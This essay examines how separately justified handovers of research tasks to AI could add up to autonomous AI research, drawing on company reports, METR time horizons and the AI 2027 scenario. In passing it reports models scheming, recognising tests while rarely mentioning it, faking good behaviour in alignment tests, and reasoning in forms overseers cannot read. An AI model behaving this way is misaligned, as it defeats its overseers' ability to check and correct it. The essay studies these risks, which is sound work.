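# How task-by-task delegation to AI can add up to autonomous AI research

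## What does it mean to hand AI research over task by task?

AI research and development is the work of making better AI models, which involves choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and deciding what enters the next model. At the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, people did nearly all of this work until a few years ago, but they now give a growing share of it to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes this change at the company. From 2023, staff asked chatbots for short snippets of code and copied them into their own files. Later, coding agents, which are AI systems that can act on a computer as well as answer questions, edited entire files. By 2026, agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work on to other agents.

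Delegation means giving an AI system a task that a person used to do, with any checks the person keeps on the work. People delegate gradually, first a function, then a file, then an afternoon of debugging. They decide to hand over each task separately, usually because the model does it well enough and much faster.

### The research loop

Research at these companies runs in a loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas.

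One example of a research project is an experiment on "attention", the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every word with every other word. "Sparse" attention compares each word with only some of the rest, which takes less computation but may give worse results. Someone first has to decide that this is worth trying ahead of everything else the team could do with the same chips. Designing the experiment involves taking an existing model, swapping in the new attention code, and picking the tests and the data for a further round of training. Somebody then has to watch the run, since training can go wrong halfway through. If the new model scores slightly lower but uses much less computation, the researcher has to decide whether the drop in score is real or caused by a bug, and whether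 a far larger model would see the same savings. Depending on the answers, the researcher abandons the idea, tries another pattern of sparsity, or argues for using sparse attention in the next model.

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about this task, among others. They described hypotheses and plans as vital but fairly quick to produce, and said coding and debugging took up most of their time, even for the senior researchers. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention and estimated that a model able to do the task alone would automate 60 percent of the job. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A third pointed out that when an agent tries a method and reports failure, it is hard to tell whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Researchers who delegate the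 coding therefore still need a way to judge the result, which they used to get from writing the code themselves.

Of all the parts of research, people have kept this sort of judgement longest. In June 2026 Anthropic still saw people as better than AI at picking the problems worth working on, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. Researchers often call this judgement "taste", though "direction-setting" is a plainer name.

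### Two plans for automating alignment research

Alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Many people in the field expect to need AI's help with it and have planned for that help in two ways.

One way to automate AI research is to build a complete automated researcher before handing over the work. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that point and gave itself four years. Before relying on the automated researcher, the team planned to check it for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside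 the model. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods would catch them. In an interview that summer, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike also described training the researcher first and then asking it to solve the larger problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Under its plan, there would have been a visible decision about whether to hand over the research, based on whether the automated researcher passed its tests.

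The other plan has no such moment, because developers consider one task at a time and move on to the next once AI can be trusted with the current one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, calls this a leading proposal to automate "an increasing fraction" of alignment research as capabilities improve. In the paper's version, developers begin with agents for empirical work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They also confirm that the agents are not "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

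The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest case for starting this way in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He sorts research by how people can tell good work from bad. In "number-go-up" work, they can judge by a single measurement. In "normal science", the questions are fuzzier (was this a useful experiment, does the explanation fit the data?), but people can still use experiments and mathematics to catch bad answers. In "conceptual research", people have little to rely on except thinking hard, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Carlsmith would begin with alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Developers could then use a great deal of that work to improve the methods of checking, which would help them automate conceptual research.

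Delegating research task by task has clear advantages. A developer can already test whether a model writes a sound evaluation script, but nobody can yet test whether some future system deserves trust with alignment as a whole. Mistakes in small tasks are also usually small. And the help arrives early, which is especially important to Carlsmith because he fears that AI labour could speed up the development of more powerful systems while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce" humans.

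Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that trusting AI with a task takes confidence in its skill and confidence that it will stick to your intentions when left alone. Carlsmith uses an example to show why skill isn't enough. An employer's code review may catch every innocent bug and still miss the bugs an employee hides on purpose, so the employer needs some evidence about the employee as well as the code.

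Carlsmith fits the second plan only partly, because he still aims at a milestone. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He denies that reaching it implies "hand-off", the point where humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and good. People might let a fully automated process run, review the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem. This arrangement is coherent, but it depends heavily on people noticing problems.

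A developer that delegates whatever it can check, in capabilities and safety research alike, could find that it hands over capabilities research first. The easiest work to check is work that aims to improve a number, and research on making AI more capable is full of it. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which the model must make a small training program run as fast as possible without failing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Safety research offers fewer such numbers, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may be harder to accelerate for that reason. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that even agents that aren't scheming could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, because so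 many alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise.

### Measuring what AI can take over

The best-known measure of which tasks AI can complete is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours. This doesn't mean that the model itself works for twelve hours or that it is reliable on such tasks. Clark puts the horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and twelve hours early in 2026. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

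Many of a researcher's chores take a few hours, so they now fall inside the horizon. Other parts of the job can't be measured this way. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) gives the example of coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. The paper, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes listing what AI research consists of and rating each item. The idea comes from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Economists use O*NET to study automation, but its entries are far too broad for cataloguing AI research. One task it gives for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean nearly anything.

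Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category divides further. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service stable for users. Every task gets an automation level from 0 to 5. The sparse-attention experiment might look like this at each level:

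| Level | What the AI does | The experiment at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | The researcher writes, runs and interprets everything alone |
| 1, marginal | Helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The researcher asks a chatbot which sparsity patterns people have tried before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | The model completes functions as the researcher types, and the researcher reads every line |
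| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; the human makes the calls and joins the pieces | The model writes the attention code and later the test script; the researcher picks the pattern and fits the two together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks whether sparse attention would pay off; an agent builds, trains, tests and reports, and the researcher queries one odd result and signs off |
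| 5, autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent does all of this, and other work builds on the result without anyone reviewing it |

Level 4 already occurs in practice. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic later reported that, on this scale, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) brought the figure to a wider public.

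The AI can do exactly the same work at Levels 4 and 5. The levels differ in whether a person supervises and approves that work, but the rubric doesn't measure how carefully the person checks it.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes that someone will find better ways to make them, perhaps through companies' internal tests. It also doesn't know which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. More fundamentally, it warns that the list describes how people work now, and that future AI systems may make progress in very different ways. Human researchers write memos to summarise what they learned, for example, but AI systems may have other ways of telling each other. Some tasks on the list would then vanish, and new ones would appear that nobody had thought to rate. A low score is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the list "would completely miss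 the action".

### Task share, acceleration and autonomy

Even if the ratings were perfect and most tasks stood at level 4, we would not know how fast AI was improving or whether people were still in charge of the research. In public discussion, people often conflate the extent of automation, the rate of AI progress and the state of human oversight. Chan and colleagues propose measuring each separately.

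Task share, meaning how much of the work AI does, is a poor guide to output on its own, because the remaining tasks can hold up all the rest. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), at METR, tried to estimate the uplift, meaning how much more a researcher produces with AI than without it. Coding is only part of the job, so merging eight times as much code doesn't mean producing eight times as much research. On standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good as the old, every model Kwa tried still gave an uplift of more than twofold, though others at METR disagree.

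Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve overall than they did before AI contributed much to research. Experiments need computing power as well as people, so a researcher who works five times as fast may only wait longer for chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or something like a 40-fold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026, guesses about fivefold. Because these estimates differ so much, nobody can infer the speed of progress from a figure for task share. METR published a separate study of acceleration in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

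Finally, autonomy describes whether the loop runs without people. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how autonomy can occur without acceleration. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, shared findings and decided what to try next. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Within those limits the loop was close to autonomous, but it didn't speed up the development of frontier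 models, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-size models.

AI can also accelerate research substantially before automating it fully. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected that the company's argument missed this possibility. People could still be choosing every question while capabilities advanced rapidly. The difference between acceleration and full automation matters because developers' safety policies tie extra duties to particular levels of capability or acceleration. Public figures cover only part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes, but no direct measure of acceleration.

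A company that delegates AI research task by task can have a good reason for each handover. Can those handovers add up to a research loop that AI runs from end to end, without anyone having decided that it should?

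## How could separately justified handovers add up to a research process nobody chose?

They could if a company judges every handover by itself and never judges the combination. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. When a company considers handing a research task to AI, it asks whether AI can do that task well enough, given the checks that people keep.
2. For each task in the research loop, the answer is eventually yes, and it is the right answer at the time.
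3. Autonomy belongs to the whole loop. Research is autonomous when people no longer change what happens anywhere in the loop, so looking at one task can't settle the matter.
4. Nobody puts the whole loop up for a decision.

If all four hold, a company can end up with research that AI runs from end to end, even though nobody decided on it and nobody made an obvious mistake. That research might be excellent or dangerous, but nobody would have examined the process as a whole before relying on it.

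The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody decides about the whole loop. The claim that autonomy is a property of the loop is close to a definition. The claim that AI will become good enough at every task is a prediction, and stubborn bottlenecks may prevent the loop from ever being fully automated. But even if the prediction is right, a company that stops to ask whether it wants to do research this way makes a choice, whichever way it answers, so the argument applies only to companies that don't ask.

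The second premise also has a catch, because a right answer can later become wrong. Suppose a team lets AI write its experiment code because a researcher studies the results closely and would notice the effects of a bug. A year later the code has proved reliable, so the team lets AI study the results as well. The first decision relied on the researcher's check, which the second decision removed, but nobody has a reason to revisit the first. The team approved each handover separately, but it might have rejected the combination if it had assessed the two together.

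### Why one handover leads to another

A person who works between two automated tasks soon has little to do except pass work from one to the other. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes this happening at OpenAI, where a team had Codex, the company's coding agent, write all the code for an internal software product. When Codex began to produce code faster than people could test it, the engineers set it up to start the app, click through it and read its logs so that it could test its own work. They also handed over almost all code review. Codex checks its own changes, asks other agents to review them and revises until every agent reviewer approves, and agents often merge the result.

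After five months, a team that began with three engineers had about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged changes. By then, Codex could go from a reported bug to a merged fix on a single prompt, bringing in a person only when it needed human judgement.

This team adopted its rule against hand-written code on purpose, so it didn't get there by accident. It was also building a product, which is easier to test than a research result, and Lopopolo warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same without similar investment. But the case does show how quickly the gaps between tasks can close once people treat every remaining manual step as a missing capability. Lopopolo reports the change after it happened, writing that the repository "recently crossed a meaningful threshold".

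Review is the connecting task that matters most here, since people could hand over everything else and still steer the research through what they approve. It is also the task that delegation strains most. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as staff pushed more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them and missed the rest. That is a real benefit, because very good engineers had missed the bugs it would have caught. However, Anthropic attributes the faulty code to those engineers, so the result measures how well Claude finds human mistakes, not how well it finds mistakes made by Claude.

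People don't have time to read everything their agents produce. Even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to do it, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. For engineering and research the figure is 424 hours per week, as Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, and a week has only 168. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. People can supervise well without reading every word, just as a manager can without reading every draft, but they have to choose what to read, and they increasingly use agents to help them choose. Hochstein's examples from the company's study include an agent that triages requests from other agents and one that reviews another agent's output.

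Anthropic calls this sort of work "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. According to the same article, agents waiting for a human accounted for 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This helps to explain why people keep cutting back their own checks, because when agents work this fast, every check looks like a delay.

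The OpenAI team lets its engineers review changes but doesn't require them to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work. He grants that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output. The trade-off is sensible for an internal app, but earlier handovers produced the high output that then became the reason for loosening the checks on them.

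Larger numbers of agents would make this much worse. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 automated researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or around a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day. The number of agents is a guess about the future, but the gap is about ten-thousandfold, so even a much smaller number would produce far more than those people could read. Lermen also expects people to stop double-checking once the first few rounds of work hold up, as researchers have found with other kinds of automation. A company may therefore stop reviewing the work in practice well before it officially decides to.

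Companies don't weigh every handover individually. At Anthropic, for example, agents pass work to other agents without a separate human decision. On the OpenAI team, background agents regularly look for code that departs from the team's rules and propose repairs. A reviewer can check most of these in under a minute before they merge automatically. People approved this arrangement once, but they don't decide which agent gets each job.

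Each handover also changes what people regard as normal. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. By March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A team deciding in 2026 whether to delegate one more task compares the proposal with how it worked last month, and hardly ever with how it worked in 2023. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, staff also move on to harder problems as soon as a new model arrives, so they don't spend the time they save on checking the old ones.

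Competition also encourages delegation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) expects firms that keep strict human oversight to be outcompeted by firms that give it up. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) similarly predicts that AI companies may feel driven to delegate most of their software research. Anthropic writes that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone would accomplish much less. A research team that wants to keep one slow check faces a smaller version of this problem, because the check takes time now and its benefit is hard to show.

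Finally, capabilities research may be automated first because it is easier to score than alignment research and, Lermen adds, harder to fake. A model can't pretend to solve a mathematics problem that it can't solve, but it can behave well in an alignment test because it has recognised the test. When Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview during testing, it found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29 percent of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1 percent. Some alignment problems can be scored too, but if this order holds, a company will automate the work that makes its models stronger before the work it could use to judge whether to trust those models as reviewers.

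### An invented example: the ten-step loop

In this invented example, each of a team's experiments involves ten decisions, from choosing the question to accepting the result. At first a person makes all ten and spends 30 minutes on each. The team runs 10 experiments a week, so the decisions take 50 hours a week, which is the most time the team ever has for them.

Every quarter the team hands one decision to AI. Output grows by about 40 percent a quarter, so after nine quarters it is about twenty times as large.

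| Quarters since the start | Experiments per week | Decisions people still make | Human minutes available per experiment | Hours per week needed to keep 30 minutes for each human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 50 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 111 | 95 |
| 6 | 74 | 4 | 41 | 147 |
| 9 | 200 | 1 | 15 | 100 |

The team has never cut the hours it spends on oversight, but human time per experiment has fallen from five hours to a quarter of an hour. Handing over decisions hasn't made people less busy. After six quarters, they make fewer than half of the original decisions. Making those as carefully as before would take almost three times as many hours, which is a good reason to hand over the next one.

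At the end, one person still approves every result, but has 15 minutes to approve an experiment in which AI made the other nine decisions, probably using an AI-written summary. If the approvals almost never change anything, the research process is autonomous in practice, and handing over the tenth decision a quarter later would make very little difference to the research.

The loss of human time would matter less if AI reviewers caught the errors that people no longer have time to find. How well they do this depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the AI that did the work.

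Suppose 10 percent of experiments contain a serious error, and any reviewer, human or AI, catches 90 percent of the errors it can see. At first the team runs ten experiments a week and makes one serious error, so a human reviewer misses one every ten weeks. At 200 experiments a week there are 20 errors. An AI reviewer that shares no blind spots with the worker misses two a week, which is twenty times as many as before because there is twenty times as much work.

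Let *s* be the share of the worker's errors that the reviewer can't detect, perhaps because the worker and reviewer come from the same model and misapply the same statistical method. The reviewer misses all of those errors and a tenth of the rest, so the total share it misses is *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*).

| Share of errors that worker and reviewers are both blind to | Errors missed per week with one AI reviewer | Errors missed per week with two |
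|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.2 |
| 30 percent | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 50 percent | 11 | 10.1 |

With a 30 percent overlap, the team misses 7.4 errors a week, or 74 times as many as when it began. Adding a second AI reviewer hardly helps, because six of those errors would get past any number of similar reviewers. If the reviewers' blind spots were independent, a second one would catch nine-tenths of the remaining errors. A process that runs until every agent reviewer approves, like the one at OpenAI, may therefore offer less reassurance than the number of reviewers suggests. Reviewers built on a different model would help if their blind spots differed. Ordinary software tests that don't depend on a model's judgement would also help.

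The team could easily miss the problem. If it tests its reviewer on old bugs that people wrote, it may well measure a catch rate of 90 percent. The worker also passes, because it gets 90 percent of experiments right. Only a test on the worker's own errors would reveal the overlap, and a team that assesses one task at a time has no particular reason to run that test. The arithmetic doesn't show how large the overlap is for real models.

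### Heaps, railways and space shuttles

A series of small, harmless-looking steps can lead somewhere quite different from where it began. The oldest version of this idea is the sorites paradox, which tradition credits to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. If a large pile of sand is a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, then a single grain left at the end is still a heap, which is absurd.

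In the same way, a manager can say of any single handover that it won't turn human-run research into AI-run research. Because this is nearly always true, it is useless as a safeguard. The comparison is limited, though, because research tasks aren't interchangeable like grains of sand. Letting AI decide which results to trust changes far more than letting it label the axes of a graph, so the boundary between human-run and AI-run research may be less blurry than the boundary of a heap.

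In a 1966 essay, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes at length, the economist Alfred Kahn described the "tyranny of small decisions", in which a hundred customers may each choose an option without being willing to vote for the combined result. He applied the term to a passenger train that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people drove or flew when conditions were good and relied on the train when they weren't. The railway couldn't cover its costs this way and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had used the train only in bad weather.

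Kahn also proposed testing such cases by asking all the residents what they would pledge each year to keep the train. If the pledges come to more than they had been spending on tickets, then to that extent the closure was a market failure. Every traveller who took the car had assumed that the train would still be there next time. Similarly, when research teams delegate a task, they assume that someone nearby still understands the work well enough to check it.

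Ithaca's thousands of travellers had no practical way to decide together. An AI company lacks that excuse, because its managers and board can ask about the whole process whenever they like. But the railway eventually had to decide whether to close the line, whereas gradual delegation may never force anyone to decide about the process as a whole.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA and its contractor came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed and all seven crew members died. After earlier flights, engineers had found seal damage that the design didn't allow for. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She found that the people involved had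 mostly followed the rules, but that what counted as acceptable had shifted.

The shuttle comparison fits the gradual loosening of review better than delegation in general. The shuttle's engineers kept seeing evidence that something was wrong, whereas a team whose AI does a task well sees evidence that things are going right, so it would be odd to call its delegation deviance. The parallel begins when a team drops a check it used to consider essential, nothing bad happens, and the team takes that as the reason to drop another.

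Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to function. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence it gave them, and their deliberate steering also becomes weaker. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, and people could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI plotting against them.

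The paper deals with the economy, culture and the state, but mentions that one could make a similar argument about research. In a laboratory, the need for human labour also acts as a check that nobody designed. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment learns how it works, may notice something strange, and can refuse to go on. Once AI writes the code, only the formal approvals remain as checks, and somebody has to maintain those deliberately. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. The argument about research loops makes a weaker assumption, that AI will become good enough at the remaining tasks. If progress stalls before then, the handovers stop too.

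### Objections

The most natural objection is that AI companies are choosing this process, since they say openly that they want to automate their research. Lermen notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted an autonomous research "intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In the 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball calls AI that builds its successors a public milestone for every frontier lab.

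This is a good objection, and it rules out the simplest form of the claim. If such a company ends up with autonomous research, it can hardly call the result an accident. But wanting autonomous research is different from deciding that it's safe. A company could announce the goal in 2026 and never settle which checks must work first, who would judge them, or what evidence would make it wait. Ball himself thinks the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as "one recognizably discrete event". So a narrower claim survives, that leaders may choose to pursue autonomous research without anyone deciding when or under what conditions it should begin.

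Clymer and colleagues write that growing automation "is unlikely to catch developers off guard", since companies can track how much code agents write and how long their tasks are. Developers will probably see these numbers rise, but that doesn't oblige anyone to decide anything. Clymer and colleagues also warn that automated development could compromise a company's systems in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert".

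The second reply, that a company can take back any task it regrets handing over, is true of most single tasks, at least early on. In the invented example, taking back one decision in the first quarter would take about 5 hours of work a week. After nine quarters it would take 100, because the team now runs 200 experiments, and taking back all nine delegated decisions would take 900. The team could run fewer experiments instead, but it would lose much of what it had gained while its rivals kept their gains.

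Taking work back from AI requires skills as well as hours. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities once AI seems about to replace them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of new technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27 to 9 percent. The company now looks for judgement and the ability to work independently, which are the qualities it would need to supervise agents or resume their work, but Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones. Some existing staff are also losing touch with the details. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The OpenAI team would find it even harder to resume the work, since no person wrote any of its code and the engineers arranged it mainly for Codex to understand. Delegation remains reversible in principle,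 but each step makes it harder to reverse, and nobody sees the combined effect when approving a single step.

The third objection is that a company could pick a line and stick to it, even though there is no natural point at which research becomes autonomous. Countries manage well with a voting age of 18, although no one becomes an adult overnight. This is correct, and a blurry boundary doesn't make the process ungovernable. The hard parts are choosing what to measure and making sure that crossing the line has consequences.

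Clymer and colleagues propose such a line. They consider most of a company's research and engineering automated if removing AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers would. Losing half the staff reduces output by at most about half, so the company crosses the line roughly when AI more than doubles what its staff produce. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated their own productivity gain from AI at about fourfold. Even if the true figure was much lower, the company may have already crossed this line, and doing so required no announcement or vote. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The definition measures how much a company depends on AI, not who is in charge, so a company could be well past the line while its researchers still chose every question and rejected half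 the answers.

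## How do scenarios such as AI 2027 picture the change?

AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed picture of how research could pass from people to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals, and has two endings. In both, AI does nearly all of the research before anyone votes on whether to rely on it.

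### What people still do at each stage

OpenBrain trains each model to be especially good at AI research and then uses it to help build the next one. The speeds below compare the company's progress on algorithms with the progress it would make without AI.

| Date in the story | Model | Speed of progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Break work into small pieces and manage the model closely |
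| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Manage teams of AIs; most scientists still have better research taste than the model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Leave the coding to AI, manage the agents and choose what to study |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 times | Mostly try to keep up; only the best researchers still add much |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | "Barely follow along" |

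By June, the best researchers no longer write code, but the models still can't fully match their taste and planning. Even so, when these researchers propose an idea, the AIs often report that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Some of their colleagues do harm by micromanaging the AIs. If OpenBrain sent all its people home, research would slow by 50 percent but would still be about five times as fast as research without AI.

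In AI 2027, people still make a difference in June. By September, they oversee the AIs roughly as OpenBrain's board oversees its staff. A board can sack a chief executive, but it learns most of what it knows about the company from the managers it oversees. People stop running the research at some point that summer. AI 2027 dates its technical milestones to the month, but it gives no date for this change.

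### The milestones and the multiplier

The speeds in the table are values of the scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 10 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in ten weeks without it. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments, so it measures more than how fast people or agents work. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

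Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four milestones and estimate a multiplier for each:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, on 5 percent of its computing power | March 2027 | 5 |
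| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates that person from the company's median researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far outperform the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

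Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master running experiments before it masters choosing them, because it's easier to tell whether code works than whether an experiment was worth doing. In their scenario, "elite human scientists" still direct large teams of agents after AI takes over the coding. The scenario therefore begins with people deciding what work AI should do, an arrangement many people find reassuring.

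AI 2027 estimates that people working without AI's help would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, though it gives a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. In its simulation, where AI does more and more of the work, the typical wait falls to about four months, and it is less than a year in nine runs out of ten. A company that waited for full coding automation before discussing who should direct its research might have only a few months for the discussion.

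These numbers are uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and even assuming a superhuman coder arrives on schedule, their 80 percent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

### Where people decide, and what they decide about

One could read the scenario as a story of drift, in which ordinary internal use of AI automates the research and the formal vote comes only after evidence of misalignment. One can test this reading against the main decisions people make in the story.

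| Date in the story | Decision |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain doubles down on this strategy with Agent-2 and keeps the model in-house |
| February 2027 | The President puts off nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements |
| June 2027 | OpenBrain trains its existing model almost continuously instead of starting giant new training runs |
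| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public |
| August 2027 | The White House focuses on winning the race with China and agrees on an emergency shutdown system |
| October 2027 | The government and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027, in the "race" ending | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally and gives it more autonomy |

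In AI 2027, the multiplier on AI research progress rises from 3 to 50 between January and September 2027. During that time, people decide about secrecy, security, training schedules and products, but nobody decides whether AI should run the research.

The table leaves out some of the most important changes because the story never presents them as decisions. In March 2027, OpenBrain adopts a design that lets Agent-3 think in long lists of numbers instead of English. The company wants a more capable model, but people can no longer follow the model's reasoning by reading it. This weakens human oversight more than anything the President or the company's leaders decide that spring. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that if AIs were still thinking in mostly honest English when they automated research, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

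In another example, set in April, OpenBrain follows OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan and checks whether Agent-3 is aligned before relying on it. The results are inconclusive. Most of the staff who know about the model assume that all is well because nothing specific suggests otherwise, and they start using it to align its successor. The plan included an explicit decision about whether to rely on the model, but in the scenario the work continues simply because no one has found a problem.

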